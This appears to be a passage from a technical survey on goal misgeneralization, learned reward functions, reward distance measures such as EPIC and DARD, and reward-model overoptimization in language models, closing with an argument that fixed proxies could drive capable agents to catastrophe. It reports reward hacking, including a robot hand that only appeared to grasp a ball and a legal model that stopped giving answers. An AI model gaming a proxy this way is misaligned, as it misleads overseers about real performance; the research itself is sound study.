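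Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explain how a version of ACE for classifying images and text finds such alternatives. It trains two classifiers together, and both must be correct on all the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, it finds the examples where the two already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. The user must supply a minimum for how often the two concepts differ in the unlabelled data. With 2,500 images and a minimum of 10%, for example, the method would pick the 125 images most likely to be "no" for the first classifier and "yes" for the second, and another 125 for the reverse.

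The unlabelled data must therefore include cases where the concepts differ, and the original CoinRun levels contain none. The method also performed poorly when Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 50% and the true rate was lower. They warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about some irrelevant feature, and then neither necessarily matches what the designers want. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* likewise finds that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the data distribution.

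Armstrong and colleagues had a "prudent" agent maximize the average of the two rewards. For a second agent, a person would look at two images, one that scored high under each reward, and pick the one that showed success. This one bit of information selected "reach the coin", and the agent then trained with that learned reward for 100,000 steps on the new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
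|---|---|
| Crude "move right" policy | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with the reward a person selected | 71.70% |

Unlike the standard agent, the best agent also went back for coins it had passed. This is better evidence that its goal had changed than its score alone, which could partly reflect extra practice on the new kind of level that the standard agent did not have. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward, so it is hard to say how many of those misses were avoidable.

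One bit was enough because there were only two candidates and the images were chosen to tell them apart. Random labels are less efficient. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which describes a related method, calculates how many random labels from the new data are enough to pick the best of N candidates with probability 1 − δ, if the best has an error rate lower than the next by Δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

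For two candidates, 95% confidence and a difference of 0.2, this comes to about 220 labels.

### What work in 2025 and 2026 has added

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a handful of unusual levels doesn't always solve the problem, despite the 2% result in CoinRun. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 of average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may stop at that policy. The same policy can lose a great deal of return in deployment if most levels there are distinguishing.

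They tested this in three grid-world games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner. In another, based on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Chests greatly outnumbered keys on ordinary levels, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but on distinguishing levels keys outnumbered chests. In both games, standard training produced the wrong behaviour until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while in the third game 1% was enough to prevent it.

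They address this by training on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that selects levels by regret keeps presenting those. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mix of levels. The worst case here is taken over levels with a known reward, rather than over possible rewards as in Lazzati and Metelli's work.

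The guarantee assumes that training can include distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct on them, and that the adversary's search is good. The strongest version in the experiments worked at every nonzero share of these levels tested, down to 0.001%, but it had access to the exact best return for each level. When the same method had to estimate that return in the keys-and-chests game, it did worse than standard training. If there are no distinguishing levels at the start, the adversary must be able to create them.

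*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization. Its example is an agent trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict what a human engineer would say, which differs from the correct answer on code designed to fool the engineer.

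None of this predicts which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to be simpler than the intended goal or to provide more frequent rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This somewhat supports describing such agents as having goals, though the scores are still a summary of behaviour.

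Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their own maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history by simulating how a few underlying variables change during training. It was accurate even for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to, but only in these small mazes.

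## Learned rewards in a gridworld and a maze

The CoinRun agents trained on a correct reward, and only their behaviour was ambiguous. A reward learned from examples can itself be wrong in unfamiliar states. Whether these errors harm a policy depends on which values are wrong and how, and two experiments from 2020 had opposite results.

### A reward network that depended on whether the goal was hidden

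Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a neural network to predict the reward in a small gridworld, where an agent earns 1 when it reaches and covers a goal block and 0 otherwise. In each episode the goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The network received one 11-by-11 greyscale image from before each move and one from after. It learned from the exact rewards for an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from noisy human judgements.

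They calculated how strongly the network's output responded to a small change in each pixel. The true reward depends on both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. But the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that it had learned a rule that gives 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in the second image and 1 if none is. On the training levels this rule gives the same rewards as the true one, because there is only one goal and the only way to hide it is to stand on it.

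They checked the guess with images they made by hand:

| Second image | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, agent elsewhere (as in training) | 0 | about 0 |
| One goal, agent covering it (as in training) | 1 | about 1 |
| No goal at all | 0 | **close to 1** |
| Two goals, agent covering one | 1 | **close to 0** |
| Many goals, agent covering one | 1 | **negative** |

Michaud and colleagues then built a gridworld with goals in both places. The network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative everywhere else, where the true reward is 0. Yet policies trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because the second block lowered the outputs without changing their order. An agent standing on one goal hides one of the two blocks, so the rule still gives a higher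 output there than anywhere else.

They also describe, but didn't build, an environment where the same network would fail completely. Unlike in the environment with two goals, the agent can make a goal disappear without reaching it, because there is an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches that object. The network outputs 1 when no goal is in view, so a policy trained on this output would go to the object and earn a true return of 0.

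The reward network that Michaud and colleagues trained on Seaquest, an Atari game, had a similar weakness. Its output depended mostly on the score display, which changes in the same frame as the reward. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network's output depended mostly on the ball. When they removed the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's became very noisy. A policy trained on these noisy outputs still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward without the display. With the display, the figures were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did no worse relative to the true one when its outputs were noisy.

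They conclude that this kind of inspection can show when a reward's outputs will change, but not whether the change affects a policy. Determining that requires a measure of the difference between rewards that ignores harmless changes.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues had proposed such a measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes potential shaping from both rewards and then correlates what is left.

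To remove shaping, choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Draw two states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second, and replace each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average over states is m adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It changes the three averages by γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm and γm − γ²m. These three changes sum to −γΦ(s′) + Φ(s), which cancels the shaping. Any two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

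Next, draw transitions from a *coverage distribution* D, calculate the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards on them, and convert it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Positive rescaling and added constants don't change correlation, so a uniform drop in the outputs, roughly what happened in the gridworld with two goals, doesn't increase the distance.

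The method is also fast because it doesn't require training policies. In a simple environment, Gleave and colleagues approximated 25 distances in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the same rewards took over four hours.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for reward R_B instead of the best policy for the true reward R_A, its regret is at most

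16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ)

The norm ‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in D.

In the four-option example there is no shaping to remove, and γ can be 0. For Candidate 2, which leads the agent to choose C, K must be 100. The distance is 0.65 and the norm is 1.22, so the bound is about 1,300, while the actual regret is 11. For Candidate 1, which leads the agent to the unsampled option D, no finite K is large enough, so there is no bound, even though the distance is exactly 0.

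In a finite environment, making D uniform over all transitions guarantees that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 400 for ten states and four actions. Leaving impossible transitions out of D makes K smaller, but K may become infinite if D leaves out possible ones. Ideally, D would resemble the behaviour of the two optimal policies, but finding those policies takes a lot of computation, which EPIC is meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues recommend a D that broadly covers plausible transitions.

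A large distance doesn't imply a large regret. If the next state were random regardless of what the agent did, every policy would have the same return, so no reward could cause regret.

### PointMaze: a good policy and a bad reward

In PointMaze, a simulated point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for it in four ways. In one, they trained a network by regression on true rewards. In another, they trained a network on comparisons of short trajectories, using the true reward to determine which was better.

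The other two rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a form of imitation learning. In AIRL, a reward network learns to tell an expert's moves from those of a *generator* policy, while the generator trains on the resulting reward to make its moves harder to tell from the expert's. One AIRL reward depended only on the state, and the other depended on both the state and the action.

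Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on each finished reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances below are to the true reward, computed over a mixture of random and expert movement, and the returns are measured with the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Generator's return | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
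| True reward | 0 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.026 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.057 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | −5.43 | **−27.3** | **−22.7** |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −5.05 | **−30.7** | **−29.0** |

The generators did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so anyone who judged the AIRL rewards by their generators would have approved them. But new policies trained on the same rewards did very badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generator made but not on the different transitions a new policy makes. A new policy starts by moving more or less at random, whereas by the end of AIRL training the generator moves much like the expert.

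The EPIC distances show that the AIRL rewards differed from the true reward by more than shaping. The failures were not due to an unlucky run either, because Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL five times and kept the best result. However, regression and preference learning used labels derived from the true reward on millions of freshly sampled transitions, while AIRL had 100,000 steps of expert behaviour and no reward labels. The experiment therefore shows that a reward that worked for an old policy can fail for a new one, but it does not show that imitation is worse than regression given equal data.

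The four learned rewards ranked in the same order whether D consisted of random movement, expert movement or the mixture. The order changed when Gleave and colleagues took D from random movement inside a tiny square that excluded the goal. The distance for the regression reward rose to 0.705, making it look worse than the state-and-action AIRL reward at 0.558. Mirage, the reward they had built to mislead such measures, had a distance of only 0.00003.

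### The problem of impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC averages the reward over moves from s to a state S′ drawn independently of s. Many of these moves are impossible, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues include them deliberately, since a move impossible in training may be possible in deployment. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward has had no training on such moves, so its values there mean little. Errors on moves that no agent could make can then dominate the EPIC distance.

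They demonstrated this with a reward that equalled the true reward plus some shaping on every possible transition, and was random noise on impossible ones. An agent in that environment can't tell the difference. But in a game where the agent dodges bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642, nearly as large as for an unrelated reward.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

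C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the second stage computes the same correlation. The last average still includes some impossible moves, since S″ need not be reachable from S′, but the two states are usually close together.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures in the ball game and in Reacher, a robot-arm task, with D taken from random movement:

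| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

Some rewards lead to higher returns than the true reward does, probably because they include shaping that makes the task easier to learn. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014 while their returns differ by about 50 points, so the size of the distance is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

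Another test supports their diagnosis. When they trained the regression network on the same kind of scrambled transitions that EPIC uses, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014 in the ball game and from 0.182 to 0.027 in Reacher.

DARD assumes that the environment's dynamics will stay similar in deployment, so it loses EPIC's robustness to changes in them. Wulfe and colleagues also prove no regret bound for it. DARD needs a transition model, and in most of their tests a learned model gave nearly the same distances as the original one. But a learned model's mistakes can hide real disagreements between rewards. For example, if two rewards for a self-driving car differ only on collisions, DARD may treat them as equivalent when the model never predicts a collision and the data contain none.

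DARD also did badly on PointMaze. Wulfe and colleagues trained their own regression reward there and found a DARD distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. Neighbouring positions in the maze have almost the same reward, so subtracting the rewards of nearby moves leaves mostly the network's small errors. With time steps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. EPIC had an advantage in this maze because the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. The learned rewards mostly ignored the next state too, so impossible next states had little effect.

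### Distances with stronger guarantees

Another problem with EPIC's bound is that it grows with the norm of the true reward, which can be huge even when all policies have similar returns. Adding 1,000 to every score in the four-option example would make the bound about 800 times larger without changing any regret. *STARC* instead measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst attainable returns, and proves that EPIC gives no bound on regret measured this way.

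The STARC distances start by replacing the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, and the average is over the states S′ that can follow s and a. This removes shaping. It also removes differences in how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states, which don't affect any policy's return. One then rescales the two rewards to the same size and measures the difference between them.

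In finite environments, the worst-case regret on this scale lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, so it is small if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated moderately better with regret (0.856) than the older measures DARD (0.782) and EPIC (0.778) did.

Reward distances estimated from samples can be far from their theoretical values. In a version of Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The copy was still the closest of the four rewards compared, so the estimates were more useful for ranking than as absolute values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with EPIC, whose exact calculation requires the reward of every transition and is feasible only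 in small environments.

All these measures also need something to compare the learned reward with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that include the true rewards, which are rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a true reward, researchers could compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and put more trust in results that many of them agree on.

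### Tests on recent reward models

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to rewards from vision-language models, which score images against a description of the task. Fine-tuning brought these rewards closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead puts the scores from two reward models on a common scale and measures the gap between their distributions. This is meant to detect differences among the highest scores, which matter most in optimization, because a comparison of averages can miss them. But comparing distributions alone would not show that two models had given the same set of scores to different answers.

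*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks methods in which a language model writes a reward as computer code and revises it after feedback on the policies trained with it. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards in the main comparison. A separate test measured the EPIC distance between the rewards from four such methods and the reference rewards supplied with the tasks. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four other simulated control tasks, it was between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

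The rewards were clearly related to the references, but their distance from the references barely correlated with benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the others. Revision didn't generally bring the rewards closer to the references. Among 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one and rose in ten.

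One possible reason is that the coverage distribution consisted of transitions from a competent policy. The test therefore gave little information about the states that a policy visits early in training, where the AIRL rewards seem to have failed. Another possible reason is that a reward can be accurate and still hard to learn from in a limited number of steps.

The reference rewards are also flawed. On two tasks that require a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A learned reward at distance zero from such a reference would have the same flaw.

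## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward

Developers often train language models on a learned reward. They start from a *reference policy*, usually a model that can already follow instructions, and sample pairs of its responses to many prompts. People pick the better response in each pair, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

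The reward model has therefore learned from the reference policy's responses, but training makes the language model produce different ones. In CoinRun, the agent encountered an unfamiliar kind of level only after somebody moved the coin. Here the optimization itself changes the distribution, because the language model can raise its average score only by producing high-scoring responses more often. As a result, both good responses and ones the reward model overrates become more frequent.

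### How a KL penalty reweights responses

Developers usually limit the change by penalizing the *KL divergence* of the new policy π from the reference policy:

KL = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], summed over responses y

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the four-option example, suppose the reference policy chooses each option as often as it occurs in the data. C makes up 1% of the data, so a policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference policy.

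Suppose training maximizes the average score r minus c times the KL divergence, so that c is the price of a nat. The best policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/c) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by the exponential of its score. A small average error on the reference policy's responses therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, as Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, because the exponential magnifies errors where scores are high.

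Candidate 2, which scores C at 2 instead of −10 and is right about everything else, shows the effect:

| Price of a nat (c) | Share of C | KL divergence | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.015 | 0.61 | **0.42** |
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 0.47 | 1.01 | −0.37 |
| 0.2 | 74.7% | 3.04 | 1.75 | −7.22 |
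| Approaching 0 | 100% | 4.61 | 2 | −10 |

When the penalty coefficient c is large, the policy mostly shifts probability from B to A, and the true reward improves slightly. As c falls, C gains on A because C's multiplier is exp(2/c) and A's is only exp(1/c). The average score then keeps rising while the true reward collapses, a stage called *overoptimization*.

D has probability zero in this reference policy, so no multiplier can bring it in. But a language model gives every possible string some probability. If the reference policy chose D once in a million times, always choosing D would cost 13.8 nats, only three times as much as C. (The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use would rise from 99 to about a million.)

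One possible remedy is to give high-reward examples more weight when fitting the reward model, since the optimized policy will favour them. Higuchi and colleagues analyse this in a simplified setting, where the reward depends on a single hidden direction in normally distributed data. Lowering the KL penalty lets the policy reach a higher reward, but it also makes the weights more extreme, which magnifies errors from limited data. These errors limit how far the penalty can be lowered, and the range of workable penalties shrinks further if the weights come from an imperfect proxy.

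### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Tracking true quality during optimization would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

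They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates n responses and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy itself. With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the reference policy's reward counts as zero, the fitted curves are

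best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

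Optimizing against larger proxies raised the gold reward to a higher peak. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

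Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gains and losses, so KL is a poor scale for comparing methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization rearranges the formula for the best policy so that c·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] serves as the reward, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and two related ones on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With loose limits on divergence, the policies performed best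 after a quarter of one pass through the data.

They attribute this partly to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three responses, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the second to the first. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so fits the data perfectly, even if it gives almost all of its probability to the third response, which nobody has judged.

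### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model. The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The data are M comparisons between pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the future prompt.

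A reference policy that ignores rewards gets μ on average. For a policy that uses the comparisons and stays within an average KL divergence of K from the reference policy, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain over μ ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit therefore comes from either the divergence or the data, whichever allows less. The proof treats them separately.

**Divergence.** Let R be the reward of the chosen response. Under the reference policy, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any t > 0, because rewards are normally distributed. A standard inequality limits how much a change of distribution can raise an average. For any quantity f, the new average of f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of exp(f). Setting f = t(R − μ) gives

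t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, so gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

**Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. For any other response, the expected reward is still μ, so choosing it brings no gain. Let Z be the amount by which the best suitable response among those compared exceeds μ, or zero if none does. The gain is at most the average of Z. At most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt on average, and exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over them. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of this, so

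t · gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

For example, if σ = 1, p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, then log(1 + 2pM) = log 601 ≈ 6.4. The ceiling rises with divergence until it reaches √12.8 ≈ 3.6 standard deviations at 6.4 nats, then stays flat. With ten times as many comparisons, it would rise only to about 4.2 standard deviations, at 8.7 nats.

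Aouad and colleagues also show how a policy can approach the ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of up to e^K suitable responses from this ranking and chooses the highest-ranked. When both budgets are large, the gain approaches σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy comparisons lead to the same formula.

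This second result requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, but in the example it is only 0.77. No policy can gain more than 3.6, but the theorem doesn't show that any policy can get close to that. With p = 0.001, the second result would apply only with at least 8 million comparisons.

The gain in this construction also never falls. The proxy is each response's expected true reward given the data, so it is correct on average for whatever responses the policy selects, and extra divergence only stops helping. The gain would fall only if the proxy systematically overrated the responses the optimizer picks.

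To test the effect of M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n. The curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward for the smallest proxies, 98.9% for the middle size and 97.2% for the largest. Reweighting the responses exponentially, instead of using best-of-n, gave nearly the same figures. When noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking, the figures for the two smaller sizes fell to about 95–96%.

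These results are good evidence of steeply diminishing returns, since a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation for the smallest proxies. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because log M without the root explained 99.0% for the same proxies and fit slightly better than the root when labels were noisy. However, the root fit better in paired tests for the two larger sizes with exact labels.

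The fits also leave a and b free, so they test the shape of the curve but not the height of its ceiling. The evaluation prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalize to responses outside their training data. The model doesn't include this generalization because its rewards are independent. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but they don't measure it.

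### Which errors are off-distribution

A falling gold reward shows that the proxy is wrong about the responses the optimizer favours, but not whether the proxy was already wrong about such responses in the training data.

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise on every response, familiar or not. Picking the highest score then partly selects for noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues calculate that each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

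Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

points of true reward. With equal variances, that is half a point. The score exaggerates the gain, but the true reward keeps rising. These errors exist throughout the training distribution, and fresh labels for familiar responses would reveal them.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of off-distribution divergence. If longer answers are better throughout the data, the proxy may reward length itself, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. They expect such errors to cause most of the decline in gold reward, and so to determine b, while noise reduces a. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately.

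A decline in true reward doesn't by itself show that the learned reward diverges off the training distribution. Candidate 2 is wrong about an option that is in the data, and the true reward in the table still collapses, because one enormous error on a rare option is very different from normal noise. Best-of-n makes errors on and off the distribution even harder to distinguish. It selects only from the reference policy's own responses, so it never leaves the support. But at n = 60,000 it selects the top-scoring of 60,000 responses, and a realistic data set contains hardly any responses that extreme for a given prompt.

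The labels can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A reward model can predict human approval perfectly and still fail to capture what people want, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake. Experiments with a gold model can't detect this problem because the gold model's score is their ground truth.

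### A legal model that stopped giving answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a failure that resembles overoptimization. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. A hand-written formula rewarded citations, legal terms and length, but not correctness. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%.

Missing answers account for the whole drop in accuracy. The model was instructed to end each response with its answer, but the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 10.9%. When it did give an answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, though only about 35 responses included one. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and their average length grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so they were often cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the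 model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a higher limit would show.

The formula was already a bad guide to correctness on the reference policy's own responses, so most of this is not off-distribution divergence. Before training, a similar score, which mostly measured length, had a slight negative relation to correctness on 84 held-out questions, which would have warned anyone who checked. The cut-off answers fit the off-distribution pattern better. The untrained model averaged 107 words and usually reached its answer, so length seldom kept it from answering until training pushed responses up to the limit.

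Accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 of 476 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only 0.007 nats. The failure therefore seems to have begun very close to the reference policy, but that figure can't be the divergence of whole responses unless much of the drop was sampling noise. Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of 0.007 nats can change the probability of any result by at most 6 percentage points on average. The log may instead give the divergence per token, which would come to about 1 nat for a response of 150 tokens.

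This formula isn't fitted to data, so more data would not fix it. Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a reward for correct answers, which they calculate must exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to score as high as the responses from late in training. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while those later responses averaged about 1.0.

### The argument that a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

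The legal model's worst responses were merely useless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed proxy would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do far more damage. The argument concerns rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

Marklund and colleagues start from two baselines. A robot controlled by an untrained network has no information about its environment or its designers' wishes, so it falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward has enough information to rearrange the world to suit that reward, and almost any such arrangement would be terrible for people. They set a safety threshold V between the values of these two behaviours and call anything below it catastrophic.

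They prove that an agent which maximizes the proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

(1/q) · KL(V, v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the average true reward from maximizing the best arbitrary reward function, plus half a standard deviation. KL(V, v) is the divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number q measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, one takes the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and q is the highest of these.

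The factor 1/q appears because designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Identifying one good outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must identify roughly 1/q good outcomes before the agent is likely to be able to reach one.

With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and q equal to one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their coding agent example, an outcome is a full record of future events that might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. They offer these figures as illustrations, not estimates, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe proxy is infeasible.

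The theorem also depends on strong assumptions:

- The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, however hard it is to find.
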